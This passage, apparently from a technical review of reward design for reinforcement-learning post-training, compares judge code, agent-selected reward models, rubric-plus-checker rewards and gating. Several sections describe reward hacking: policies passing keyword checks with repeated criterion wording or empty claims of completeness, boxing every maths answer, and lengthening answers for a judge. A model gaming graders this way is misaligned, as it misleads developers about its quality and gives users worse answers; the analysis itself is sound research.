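| 9 and 0 | +1 | +1 |

When all nine criteria are scored, GRPO normalizes any difference between the two scenes to advantages of +1 and −1, so a lead of one criterion counts as much as a lead of nine. When one criterion is drawn at random for each scene, the expected advantage is proportional to the lead. The expected updates therefore differ, even though the expected rewards are the same. In this example, the noisier single-draw version arguably treats the scenes more sensibly.

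For a single prompt, the noisy version's update still has the right direction on average. *GradAlign* (2026) shows that when rewards are either 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of a prompt's expected update but not its direction. This also applies to scoring on a randomly chosen criterion, if the criterion is drawn separately for each answer, because that reward is also 0 or 1. The division does change how much weight prompts get relative to each other. In large groups, a prompt whose answers pass 90% of the criteria on average gets about 1.7 times the weight of one whose answers pass half.

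If all the answers in a group share one draw, this reweighting changes how much each criterion counts. A criterion that 90% of answers pass gets about 1.7 times the weight of one that half of them pass, so the policy no longer learns from an equally weighted average. It is unclear whether JC-RL shares draws this way, because Chauhan describes the draw as "per sample" in one place and "per step" in another.

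A format gate causes a separate problem if the format check is one of the nine criteria. Suppose a scene passes the other eight but has no title. With all nine checked, the gate gives it −1. With one criterion drawn at random, the program notices the missing title only one time in nine, and the expected reward is

(8 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 9 = 7/9

The policy would learn that titles hardly matter. Running the format check on every answer and drawing only from the other criteria solves this. Penalties should likewise either run every time or be part of a properly weighted draw.

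More generally, checking one randomly drawn criterion can estimate an average score, but not a score that depends on several criteria together. VerIF gives credit for hard constraints only if an answer passes all of them. An answer that passes eight of nine should therefore get zero, but checking one constraint at random would give it 0.89 on average.

### An unbiased estimate of the wrong thing

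Even where the proof holds exactly, it shows only that the random reward matches the average of the nine functions, not that this average matches what the user wanted. The passage about the electricity company passes all three functions in the example, so any draw from those three gives it full marks. Repeating the draws would remove the noise, but the reward still wouldn't reflect the passage's lack of grief.

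The rubric may already omit part of what the user wants, and code that implements it perfectly would keep the omission. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows that if a model-written rubric leaves out an essential criterion, an answer can violate that criterion without losing any reward. In one of its examples, the rubric checks only whether the answer names the right capital, so an answer with another factual error still earns full marks.

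More is lost when the coding model writes the functions. Chauhan points out that the quality of the reward depends on how well the model can turn criteria like "emotional resonance" and "empathy" into Python, and that the JC-RL paper doesn't test this. A fairly simple test would be to have human readers judge a few hundred answers on each criterion and measure how often the functions agree with them, before and after training. Without such a test, a score of 70.05 could mean that the functions capture empathy fairly well, or that the benchmarks mostly reward things that are easier to code, such as structure and detail.

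Chauhan also describes the execution of judge code as "non-hackable". An answer can't raise its score by persuasion, as it might with a judge model, but a policy can still learn to pass the code's checks without giving the user a good answer. Elsewhere in the same review, Chauhan warns that models may meet each criterion separately while writing poor answers overall. Drawing the criteria at random doesn't prevent this, because a trick that passes a check earns the same reward on average.

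*OPD Before RL* (2026) lists several such tricks in its instructions for a judge model that looks for them. An answer may repeat the wording of a criterion, claim to be complete and well organised, or list what it ought to discuss without discussing it. For each criterion, the judge decides whether an ordinary grader would accept the answer, and then whether the answer still deserves credit without these shortcuts. A keyword function can't make that distinction, so four apologies could earn full marks for warmth in the condolence note.

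Training can favour mediocre outputs even when the policy isn't exploiting flaws in the judge code. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* finds that policy gradient methods can be drawn towards outputs with mediocre proxy rewards, which slows progress towards better ones. If competent but dull scenes usually pass six of the nine functions, the policy may learn to write dull scenes reliably before it samples anything better.

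Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe reward hacking as overfitting to a single version of the rubric. Their general formula averages the reward over several rubrics for the same prompt. For JC-RL, this would mean generating several rubrics and drawing from all of their functions. A criterion that one rubric omits might then appear in another. Extra rubrics would help little with the lighthouse keeper's grief, because any competent rubric would already include it and a list of words can't detect it.

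## An agent that writes a verifier or fetches a reward model: RLAR against a GPT-5 judge

JC-RL writes code for every prompt, even when the rubric requires the response to convey grief. RLAR (Reinforcement Learning from Agent Rewards) instead lets a model decide for each prompt whether code is the right tool. An agent running on GPT-5 picks a scorer for each training prompt. If it has no suitable scorer, it writes a Python function or downloads an existing reward model.

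### Writing a scorer or finding one

The agent first gives the task a label of up to three words, such as "English-French translation". To make a scorer in code, it lists three to five possible measures and writes a function for the one it needs. Some measures are explicit rules, such as an exact match with the reference answer, and others are standard formulas for comparing texts. RLAR calls this route CodeVerify.

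Each function takes the prompt, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and returns a number. Having the reference answer makes writing such a function much easier than the coding model's task in JC-RL, at least in maths.

In the other route, WrapLLM, the agent searches for reward models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and reads their documentation. It then writes a script that loads the model and returns its score. The agent found 21 candidates and got 10 working. Six of the others had the wrong architecture, three had too little documentation, and two were too large for the team's hardware. The team acknowledges that the agent relies on developers' descriptions of their own models, so a misleading description could lead it to a bad model.

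The system checks only that each new function returns a number without crashing when called on a made-up prompt, answer and reference. Of 118 functions, 112 passed, but a function that always returned 1 would pass too. AutoIF's cross-validation was stricter because it ran every function on test cases with expected verdicts.

This matters because the agent didn't limit itself to things that code can check. Of the 118 functions, 102 enforce rules. Many of these have names like "exact numeric match" and "unit consistency", but others are meant to measure clarity, politeness, genre adherence and the absence of unsupported claims. Code can only approximate those qualities, and the check wouldn't show whether it does so well.

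### What the agent chose

The agent rarely used its own code. Across more than 8,000 training prompts, it sent 96.4% of scoring calls to trained reward models. One general-purpose model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, handled 52.5% of all calls. For translation, the agent mostly chose Seed-X-RM-7B, a reward model built for that purpose. When it did use code, it often used it to match numbers in maths answers.

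Although GPT-5 would write a politeness function, it rarely chose one when a reward model was available. The comparison with a GPT-5 judge therefore mainly tests small, specialised judge models against one large, general one, and code plays a smaller part.

Code still seems to have been important where the agent used it. Removing CodeVerify significantly lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on LeetCode programming problems. Removing WrapLLM hurt dialogue and translation, and picking tools at random hurt almost everything. A few hundred exact checks may help a lot because general reward models are so poor at checking answers. Llama-3.1-8B solved 60.5% of GSM8K before training and 11.3% after training with the Skywork model as its sole reward.

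Ruth's condolence note would probably go to the Skywork model, the fallback when the agent finds no specialised reward model. Writing essays and filling in missing passages made up 91% of the prompts where it found none. RLAR picks one tool for each prompt, so the Skywork model would have to judge the 120-word limit as well as the note's warmth.

### The results by domain

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 80 steps on a mixture of tasks, once with RLAR and once with a GPT-5 judge. The judge's prompt includes the reference answer, and the judge returns a score from 0 to 10. In the table, BLEU measures how much of a translation's wording matches a reference, and the ratings come from GPT-5.

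| Benchmark | Llama, untrained | Llama, GPT-5 judge | Llama, RLAR | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, GPT-5 judge | Qwen, RLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 60.50 | 71.95 | 73.61 | 31.99 | 91.96 | 93.70 |
| Hendrycks MATH | 49.80 | 43.20 | 54.60 | 19.80 | 56.20 | 59.80 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 3.33 | 16.67 | 20.00 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 0.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 13.33 |
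| LeetCode (programming) | 11.21 | 7.17 | 11.66 | 6.28 | 21.52 | 23.31 |
| MBPP (programming) | 41.17 | 45.17 | 43.18 | 14.27 | 18.17 | 19.30 |
| Flores translation, BLEU | 21.04 | 20.35 | 26.73 | 28.46 | 28.31 | 31.12 |
| Flores translation, rating | 77.27 | 82.50 | 74.83 | 84.00 | 89.77 | 86.49 |
| WMT24 translation, BLEU | 26.39 | 26.37 | 29.80 | 32.50 | 32.64 | 36.07 |
| WMT24 translation, rating | 79.24 | 84.42 | 79.54 | 84.46 | 88.93 | 86.67 |
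| UltraChat (dialogue), rating | 68.97 | 71.32 | 67.03 | 71.70 | 78.32 | 74.81 |

RLAR did better on the six maths and programming benchmarks, averaging 33.8 with Llama, against 30.1 for the GPT-5 judge, and 38.2 with Qwen, against 35.8. The judge scored higher only on MBPP with Llama. Some gaps are tiny. Each AIME benchmark combines that year's two 15-question exams, so a single question is worth 3.33 points. The clearest difference is on Hendrycks MATH with Llama, where training with RLAR raised the untrained model's score by almost five points and training with the GPT-5 judge lowered it by more than six.

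In dialogue and translation, the policy trained on GPT-5's ratings always scored higher than the one trained with RLAR, by 2.3 to 7.7 points. With Llama, RLAR training slightly lowered the dialogue rating.

These ratings are hard to interpret because GPT-5 judged the answers during one of the two training runs and then rated the final answers of both. A policy that had learned GPT-5's preferences would score well whether or not people shared them. GPT-5 also supplied reference answers, wrote RLAR's tools and chose among them, so RLAR isn't independent of it either. The maths and programming results are much more reliable, because they depend on correct answers and working code. Settling the dialogue and translation results would require human readers or at least an unrelated judge.

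RLAR averages 41.7 overall for Llama and 47.2 for Qwen, compared with 39.9 and 45.9 for the GPT-5 judge. These averages count each translation benchmark as the mean of its BLEU score and its GPT-5 rating, so the size of RLAR's lead depends partly on the weight given to BLEU.

### Format and length

The untrained Qwen's maths scores are suspiciously low, and answer format probably explains much of this. GSM8K prompts asked for the answer after four hash marks, while Hendrycks MATH prompts asked for it in a box. When Qwen was trained with any one of three ordinary reward models, its GSM8K score fell to zero because it had started to put every answer in a box. Training with one of the three, the translation reward model Seed-X, raised its Hendrycks MATH score from 19.8% to 72.6%, higher than with RLAR, though a translation reward is unlikely to have taught Qwen much mathematics.

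RLAR kept the two formats apart, and so did the GPT-5 judge, with 92.0% on GSM8K. The team describes the boxed answers as reward hacking that RLAR resists, but this result doesn't establish a need for code, because a strong judge that can see a reference answer may also notice a wrong format, or at least not reward it.

The two methods differ more clearly in answer length. Training on GPT-5's ratings made Llama's answers 33% longer and Qwen's 37% longer, while RLAR made both models' answers about 7% shorter. The team attributes the growth to judge models' bias towards verbosity. Some of the extra text may have been useful, since the dialogue ratings also rose, but those ratings came from the same judge.

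### A hand-designed reward that made Llama worse

The researchers also designed a reward by hand. It used exact matching for maths, test results for programming, an equal mix of BLEU and Seed-X for translation, and the Skywork model for dialogue. Qwen trained with this simple reward averaged 44.4, not far below its average with the GPT-5 judge, and its 95.3% on GSM8K was the best result on that benchmark.

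With Llama, it averaged 33.6, which is worse than no training. The GSM8K score fell from 60.5% to 42.4%. This is odd, because the maths reward was based on exact match, as the benchmark is. The team credits RLAR's advantage to additional test cases and stricter checks on mathematical formatting. That may be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why training on exact match would lower the exact-match score.

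Interference between tasks is another possibility. Llama's answers shrank to half their original length under the hand-designed reward. Translation rewards short answers that contain only the translation, and a policy that learns to answer maths prompts just as briefly may skip the working it needs to reach the right number. Training on the maths prompts alone would test this guess.

### Cost and routing

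Training with the GPT-5 judge used about 120 million tokens and more than 288 GPU-hours, while RLAR used 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours. The judge reads all eight answers that the policy samples for each prompt, whereas RLAR uses GPT-5 only to choose or build a scorer. Most of the reduction comes from replacing GPT-5 with small reward models rather than with code. Those models ran on a second cluster of eight GPUs, so RLAR's advantage in GPU-hours is smaller if the 72 hours exclude that cluster.

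The system depends on the agent choosing a good reward model. The team tested this on 400 prompts from RewardBench-V2, which pairs each prompt with one good answer and three worse ones. The agent saw the answers and a description of each of 50 leading reward models, then named the model most likely to clearly favour the good answer. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, the chosen model succeeded 90.4% of the time. The success rate was 87.2% for the best single reward model, 78.4% for a random choice, and 77.9% when the scores of the top ten models were averaged. A perfect choice would have reached 93.5%.

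The agent beat the best single model by about 13 prompts, a modest lead at best. The weakest category was precise instruction following, where the best single model succeeded 57.1% of the time and even perfect choices of reward model would have reached only 76.2%. Such instructions are often easy to check in code, but this test offered the agent only reward models.

### BLEU as a stand-in for a good translation

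The choice of scorer can affect the apparent result, most clearly in translation. On Flores, RLAR raised Llama's BLEU score by 5.7 points, while GPT-5's rating of the translations fell by 2.4. Training on GPT-5's ratings lowered BLEU by 0.7 and raised the rating by 5.2. Whether RLAR improved Llama's translations therefore depends on which measure better reflects translation quality.

BLEU is a short program that compares word sequences. For sequences of one and two words, the version in RLAR's results, the usual formula is

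BLEU = B × √(p_1 p_2)

Here p_1 is the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, p_2 is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and B is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Tuesday after the vote", and the policy produces these two translations:

- "The minister stepped down on Tuesday following the vote."
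- "The minister resigned on Tuesday before the vote."

The first means the same as the reference. It shares 6 of its 9 words and 3 of its 8 word pairs, so it scores √(6/9 × 3/8) = 0.50. The second gets the order of events wrong but shares 7 of its 8 words and 5 of its 7 word pairs, so it scores 0.79. If these two were a GRPO group, training would push the policy towards the error.

Comparisons with human judgments suggest that such cases are common. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) cites a large shared evaluation of translation metrics from 2022, which found that word-overlap scores correlated poorly with human ratings and recommended no longer using them. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU's agreement with human judges was moderate for translation into Spanish but close to random for translation into Esperanto. Metrics learned from human ratings agreed with the judges substantially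 better in both directions.

RLAR's results can't show what happens when BLEU is the reward, because the agent sent most translation prompts to Seed-X. Other rewards that don't contain BLEU also raised the BLEU score. Training Llama on a second Skywork model alone brought its Flores BLEU score to 26.4, almost the same as RLAR, without lowering GPT-5's rating. The hand-designed reward is more informative because BLEU made up half of its translation score. With Llama, it raised the Flores BLEU score by 5.6 points and lowered GPT-5's rating by 6.6, but with Qwen both measures rose.

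Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, ran a cleaner comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on translation between English and Chinese, and changed only the quality score in the reward. One run used BLEU, another used COMETKiwi (a model trained on human ratings that reads the source and the translation), and a third added the two together. A third metric, XCOMET, served only for evaluation. These are the results for English to Chinese:

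| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Each reward mostly raised scores on its own kind of metric. Training on BLEU raised BLEU by nine points but barely raised XCOMET, and from Chinese to English it lowered XCOMET by nearly three points. Training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by eight points but raised XCOMET by more than nine. According to Feng and colleagues, the BLEU policy translated more literally, while the COMETKiwi policy kept closer to the meaning. XCOMET isn't a neutral measure, since it belongs to the same family of learned metrics as COMETKiwi, but that doesn't easily explain why training on BLEU alone brought so little improvement.

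The combined reward did well on all three measures, which suggests that BLEU can be useful alongside a model. An experiment on Tibetan and Chinese found the opposite. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, rewarded a policy for translations close in meaning to the reference, as measured by a separate language model. They also used a simple script to check the alphabet of each answer, so that the policy wouldn't mix the two languages. The policy reached a similarity of 0.72 with this reward. Adding BLEU lowered the similarity to 0.62, and removing the script as well lowered it to 0.23. Similarity was both the reward and the test, so these scores may understate what BLEU contributed, but the mixed-language answers were a real failure that the script prevented.

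A judge model sometimes prefers the translation with the higher BLEU score. Zhang and colleagues compared their policy with a model trained to imitate the references, which had higher word overlap with them. GPT-5.2 preferred the imitation-trained model's translations 59% of the time and the policy's 34%. For headlines, where many wordings are acceptable, it preferred the policy's output by 51% to 35%. Overlap with one reference is probably a better guide when the source text leaves the writer less freedom.

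The same problem arises when researchers use BLEU only for evaluation. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026), a translation policy trained on a learned metric and judge models scored lower on BLEU than models trained to imitate references. The paper argues that this was to be expected because BLEU can undervalue a valid paraphrase, and it relies mainly on other measures.

BLEU did surprisingly well in one study outside translation. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used it as the only GRPO reward for general instruction following, comparing each answer with one or more reference responses. Across four benchmarks, the trained models performed about as well as models trained with a reward model, and BLEU could score answers up to 48 times as fast. BLEU agreed with reward models most in writing and code, and poorly in maths, probably because the same mathematical expression can be written in many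 ways.

With a good reference, BLEU can supply the rough ranking that GRPO needs. But most of the meaning then comes from the reference, and the program only measures how closely the wording matches it. To use BLEU for Ruth's note, someone would first have to write a good condolence note, and training would then reward the policy for using the same words.

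## Code for hard constraints, models for the rest: prompt-level reward specifications

RLAR gives each prompt a single scorer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the scoring between code and a judge model. Code checks the explicit constraints and the model scores the rest, so code never scores meaning, even by proxy. VerIF made a similar split for prompts built around constraints. Weng's team extends it to creative writing and decision support, where many prompts contain nothing for code to check.

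### Writing the criteria in advance

The criteria for each prompt are complete before the policy writes any answers. A small model first sorts the prompt into one of six types, such as creative writing or decision support. GPT-5 then follows advice for that type to write a rubric of weighted criteria, which should distinguish between several decent answers. For creative writing, at least half the criteria should assess more than whether some element appears. GPT-5 sees only the prompt, without a reference answer.

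Separately, Qwen3-30B-A3B lists the prompt's hard constraints. It can choose from eleven types, including word counts, required keywords, opening words and banned punctuation, and its instructions tell it to leave out anything doubtful. It should ignore "positive" and "well-structured", as well as "at least 200 words in the main body", because checking that would require identifying where the main body begins. A request to discuss a topic doesn't produce a check that the topic's name appears. The same model then turns each listed constraint into a Python function.

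This process extracted 8,887 constraints from about 5,000 of VerIF's training prompts, or 1.8 per prompt. Nearly a third require a word or phrase to appear, 22% set the number of paragraphs, 18% specify how the answer begins, and only 7% limit its word count.

For Ruth's note, the process would probably produce two checkers, one for the length and one for the name Henry. The ban on religion and the request for warmth would go into the rubric.

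### Three scores and an over-long note

During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judges each criterion separately as "yes", "part" or "no", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The weighted average is the rubric score, s_r. In another call, the model rates the whole answer from 0 to 10, and a tenth of that rating is the global score, s_g. This is meant to catch problems that separate criteria miss, such as a note that meets every demand but reads like a list. The code score, s_c, is the share of checkers that the answer passes. The reward is

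R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

or, if the prompt has no checkers,

R = (s_r + α·s_g) / (1 + α)

The weight α is 1 when the system ranks existing answers. During training it falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, so on prompts with checkers, code supplies a third of the reward's total weight at the start and half at the end. Weng and colleagues expect answers to the same prompt to become more alike in overall quality, which makes the global score less useful for distinguishing them, but they didn't test other schedules.

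Suppose the policy writes Ruth an eloquent note of 150 words and a plainer one of 100. Both mention Henry, but only the plain note is within the limit of 120 words:

| Note | s_r | s_g | s_c | Reward without code, α = 1 | Reward with code, α = 1 | Reward with code, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloquent, 150 words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Plain, 100 words | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

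The code score reverses the ranking, though only narrowly at the start of training. In general, an answer that breaks one of *n* constraints still beats an answer that meets them all if

Δs_r + α·Δs_g > 1/n

where Δs_r and Δs_g are its leads on the two judge scores. The eloquent note leads by 0.2 on each, which adds up to 0.4 and falls short of 1/2. If the user had also asked for the note to begin "Dear Ruth", and both notes did, *n* would be 3 and the eloquent note would win. Each constraint becomes cheaper to break as a prompt gains more of them. By the end of training, when α is 0, the eloquent note would need a prompt with at least six constraints to win.

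The team also changed how rewards become advantages. It subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation:

A_i = 6 × (R_i − mean(R))

At the start of training, the two notes get advantages of −0.1 and +0.1, whereas GRPO's usual formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, would give −1 and +1. A small difference in reward therefore produces a small update. In a diagnostic run, the policy improved faster and reached a higher reward without this division.

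### How much code adds to ranking

Weng and colleagues first tested the scores on RewardBench v2 with two judge models:

| Scores used | Qwen3-30B-A3B, overall | Qwen3-30B-A3B, precise instructions | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, overall | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 66.3 | 34.4 | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| Rubric only | 72.2 | 41.7 | 77.0 | 54.4 |
| Rubric and global | 76.5 | 44.2 | 84.7 | 68.3 |
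| Rubric, global and code | 78.1 | 53.8 | 85.1 | 71.0 |

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the full reward raised the overall score from 66.3 to 78.1 and the score on precise instructions from 34.4 to 53.8. Adding code to the other two scores accounts for 9.6 points of the gain on precise instructions, about half, but only 1.6 of the 11.8 points gained overall. With the stronger judge, code added 2.7 points on precise instructions and 0.4 overall. Code may well become less useful as judge models improve, but two judges are too few to be sure.

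The rubric contributed more, and part of its benefit probably came from GPT-5's knowledge. For maths problems, GPT-5 is instructed to write the correct answer into a criterion if it is confident of it, so the judge only has to compare answers with that criterion. Qwen3-30B-A3B's maths score rose from 70.9 with the global rating to 82.5 with the rubric alone. The paper argues that these results isolate the effect of the reward design because the judge stays the same, but the full reward also draws on a second, stronger model. GPT-5 isn't essential, since the overall score was 84.5 with rubrics from the open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, compared with 85.1 with GPT-5's. However, the open model is also much larger than the judge.

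### Gains in training

The team then trained four policies on about 13,000 prompts: 5,000 from VerIF's data, 5,000 writing tasks and 3,000 synthetic requests for help with decisions. Each cell gives the score before and after training:

| Policy | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2.0 | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1 ± 0.4 → 69.2 ± 0.3 | 13.4 ± 0.8 → 21.3 ± 0.2 | 2.7 ± 0.3 → 4.1 ± 0.4 | 37.8 ± 1.3 → 44.9 ± 1.5 | 50.4 ± 0.5 → 59.3 ± 0.5 | 7.5 |
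| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 ± 0.2 → 86.5 ± 0.2 | 29.4 ± 0.8 → 35.9 ± 0.2 | 14.7 ± 0.7 → 22.0 ± 0.9 | 59.4 ± 1.5 → 79.8 ± 1.8 | 70.0 ± 0.5 → 76.4 ± 0.4 | 8.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83.5 ± 1.0 → 89.8 ± 0.6 | 50.8 ± 2.4 → 57.3 ± 0.6 | 28.3 ± 1.1 → 47.8 ± 1.5 | 80.4 ± 1.2 → 83.3 ± 1.3 | 76.3 ± 0.5 → 81.4 ± 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 ± 0.1 → 87.5 ± 0.4 | 35.9 ± 1.0 → 39.3 ± 0.7 | 30.6 ± 0.9 → 38.5 ± 1.0 | 77.3 ± 1.3 → 82.6 ± 1.4 | 74.4 ± 0.5 → 79.2 ± 0.4 | 4.7 |

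Every policy improved on every benchmark. The spreads are standard deviations over three runs. The untrained models have spreads too, so the runs seem to be repeated evaluations rather than repeated training. The spreads therefore probably understate how much the results would vary if the team trained each policy again.

GPT-4.1 graded Arena-Hard and the two writing benchmarks but played no part in the training reward, so these scores are easier to trust than RLAR's dialogue ratings. The team also had three non-expert readers compare 150 pairs of answers from the trained and untrained versions of the 7-billion-parameter policy. By majority vote, they preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.7% of pairs and the untrained policy's in 8.7%, and called the rest ties.

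To find out what code contributed, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter policy again with the same prompts and settings but different rewards:

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.1 ± 0.4 | 13.4 ± 0.8 | 50.4 ± 0.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 ± 0.5 | 17.9 ± 1.0 | 58.7 ± 0.3 |
| Rubric and global | 65.7 ± 0.3 | 19.3 ± 0.7 | 58.4 ± 0.4 |
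| Rubric, global and code | 69.2 ± 0.3 | 21.3 ± 0.2 | 59.3 ± 0.5 |

Code added 3.5 points on IFEval, 2.0 on IFBench and 0.9 on WritingBench. The WritingBench gain is small enough to be chance variation between training runs. The scores show no sign that checking constraints made the writing worse, a risk suggested by the flower-shop answer made of repeated keywords. A run with code alone would have tested this more directly, but the team didn't include one.

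Most of the improvement on IFEval (8.6 of 12.1 points) came without any code, which is consistent with VerIF's ablation. The Skywork model, used alone, nearly matched the full reward on WritingBench but slightly lowered the IFEval score. The rubrics and checkers therefore helped mainly with instruction following, and added little to writing that an existing reward model couldn't provide.

This design also doesn't save much computation, because the judge still reads every answer. A training step took 313 seconds with a rule-based reward and 449 seconds with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the judge, even though judging overlapped with answer generation. The judge needed 16 GPUs of its own.

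### Writing the rubric after seeing the answers

A rubric written in advance may not mention what separates two answers. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, therefore have a judge model follow a fixed guide to write a new rubric for each pair. In their system, OpenRS, the judge lists the differences between the two answers, writes weighted criteria that address them, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. If one condolence note described a memory and the other offered help, this rubric could weigh the two against each other, whereas a rubric written in advance might give both notes full marks for being specific. During training, the system picks one answer in each group at random as a reference and compares the others with it.

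Like Weng's system, OpenRS uses code for checkable constraints such as length and format. The reward for answer *i* is

R_i = s_i + γ Σ φ_c

where s_i is the weighted average of the judge's scores against the reference answer, φ_c is +1 if the answer satisfies constraint *c* and −1 if it doesn't, and γ sets the weight of the constraints. Breaking a constraint costs 2γ however many others there are, so a long list doesn't make each one cheaper to break, as it does in Weng's formula. But because s_i can only range from −2 to 2, a long list of constraints could outweigh the judge.

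OpenRS seems to judge better when it sees the answers before writing the rubric. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the judge, it scored 90.7 on RewardBench v2, compared with 86.2 when it wrote the rubric from the prompt alone. This is evidence against writing rubrics in advance, but writing one for every comparison takes a lot of compute. Jia and colleagues ran the judge on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each training step.

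Replacing an ordinary reward model with OpenRS raised a policy's average score over five benchmarks from 68.4 to 71.3. Its IFEval score rose only from 82.3 to 83.0, while its score on IFScale, a harder test of instruction following, rose from 54.8 to 59.0. The comparison doesn't include a run without the constraint checks, so it is unclear how much those checks contributed.

The results for small judges are a clearer argument for using code. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, OpenRS scored 92.9 on the maths part of RewardBench v2 but only 26.9 on precise instructions, where the 235-billion-parameter judge scored 73.5. A team that can't afford such a large judge has more to gain from checking those instructions with code.

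### Adding or gating

Both systems add the code score to the judge's score, so good writing can make up for a broken constraint. A gate that sets the reward to zero when any check fails would prevent this, including for the eloquent note.

In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) recommend a gate after one of their training runs went wrong. They trained Qwen3-4B to write tools for language models. Each tool is a Python function with a description that gives the function's name and parameters. If the description names a function that isn't in the code, no model can call the tool, and a program can detect this mismatch exactly.

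In an early version, the program gave such a tool zero, while the judge model's rules only halved the tool's score. If the halved score was 0.4 and the judge's score had a weight of 0.5, the useless tool would earn 0.2, and training would make it more likely if its group's average was lower. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to zero whenever a hard check fails and listing the hard constraints in the judge's instructions.

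This advice is reasonable, but the failed run isn't strong evidence for it. The share of attempts that failed the structural check fell from 34.9% to 2.6% in five training steps, then climbed to 28.6% over the next two. But according to the same paper, the system filtered out these attempts before the judge scored them, so the judge can't have rewarded them directly. A more plausible part of the explanation is that the judge had favoured code split into many helper functions, and the policy took this style so far that it left out the function named in the description. A gate wouldn't have prevented that, though clearer instructions to the judge might have.

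Tam and colleagues didn't compare training with and without the gate, and their final system doesn't apply it strictly. The published formula still gives a tool half the judge's score when the function's name or parameters differ between the description and the code.

Gates make most sense when a violation leaves the answer worthless. A tool that nobody can call is useless, however good its code is. But a condolence note of 125 words is nearly as good as one of 119, so giving it zero would teach the policy that it is no better than an empty page.

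A gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. Suppose a prompt has five constraints, the policy meets each one 60% of the time, and its failures are independent. An answer then meets all five with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. In a group of 16 answers, the chance that none does is

(1 − 0.078)^16 ≈ 0.27

In about a quarter of such groups, every answer would earn zero, whereas an additive reward could still rank the answers. This problem shrinks as the policy improves, so a developer could start by adding the scores and introduce a gate later. Weng's falling α has a slightly similar effect, since it gives the code score more weight over time.

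Weng and colleagues also measured how often an additive reward ranks a compliant answer first. They took 100 prompts, each with 16 answers that differed in which checks they passed, and scored every group ten times. The top answer passed all the checks 48.0% of the time without the code score and 69.5% with it. This improvement is partly due to using the same checkers to compute the code score and to test compliance. Even with the code score, an answer that failed at least one check came first 30.5% of the time, although some groups may not have contained a fully compliant answer.

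The more informative result from this experiment is that adding code reduced how often an answer's advantage changed sign between scorings, from 18.6% of the time to 11.8%. These changes came from randomness in the judge's scores, and they mean training would have encouraged an answer on one occasion and discouraged the same answer on another.

### When the extractor misreads a constraint

Every checker depends on the model that extracted its constraint. If that model misses a constraint, the rubric may still cover it. Misreading a constraint is worse, because the code then consistently rewards the wrong thing.

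As an example of constraints to leave to the judge, the instructions give a prompt that asks for an article with at least 200 words in the main body and no more than five sentences in the conclusion. If the extractor still produced a five-sentence limit for the whole article, normal articles would fail the check, while an article written as five very long sentences would pass. With no other checkers, an article that failed would lose a third of a point at the start of training and half a point at the end.

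Adding the code's score to the judge's limits the damage when every answer fails the check. All the answers lose the same amount, so subtracting the group's mean cancels the loss and the judge's scores still determine the ranking. With a gate, every answer would get zero. If one of the 16 answers passed by using five enormous sentences, it would be the only one with a positive advantage, no matter how badly it read. The case for gating therefore depends on how reliably the constraints are extracted.

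A correctly extracted constraint can still produce a faulty checker. A sample function in Weng's instructions tests whether an answer is in English by rejecting any text that contains Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Cyrillic or Arabic characters. An English essay on Li Bai that gave the poet's name in Chinese would fail, and the policy could learn to leave out the Chinese characters. The system runs each new checker once to check that it runs without crashing, which wouldn't reveal this fault. AutoIF's test cases might reveal it if one of them included such an essay.

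The paper gives no error rate for the extractor or the checkers, but one result in the ranking tests may reflect their mistakes. Adding code lowered the score on the factual part of RewardBench v2 in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.8 points. Misread constraints could explain the drop, but so could real constraints that the more accurate answer broke. The loss is small compared with the gains on precise instructions.

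The checkers are fixed before training starts, so a misreading of a constraint affects every answer to that prompt. A judge that writes code while judging, such as TIR-Judge, can interpret the constraint again each time.

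## Judge models that write code while judging: TIR-Judge

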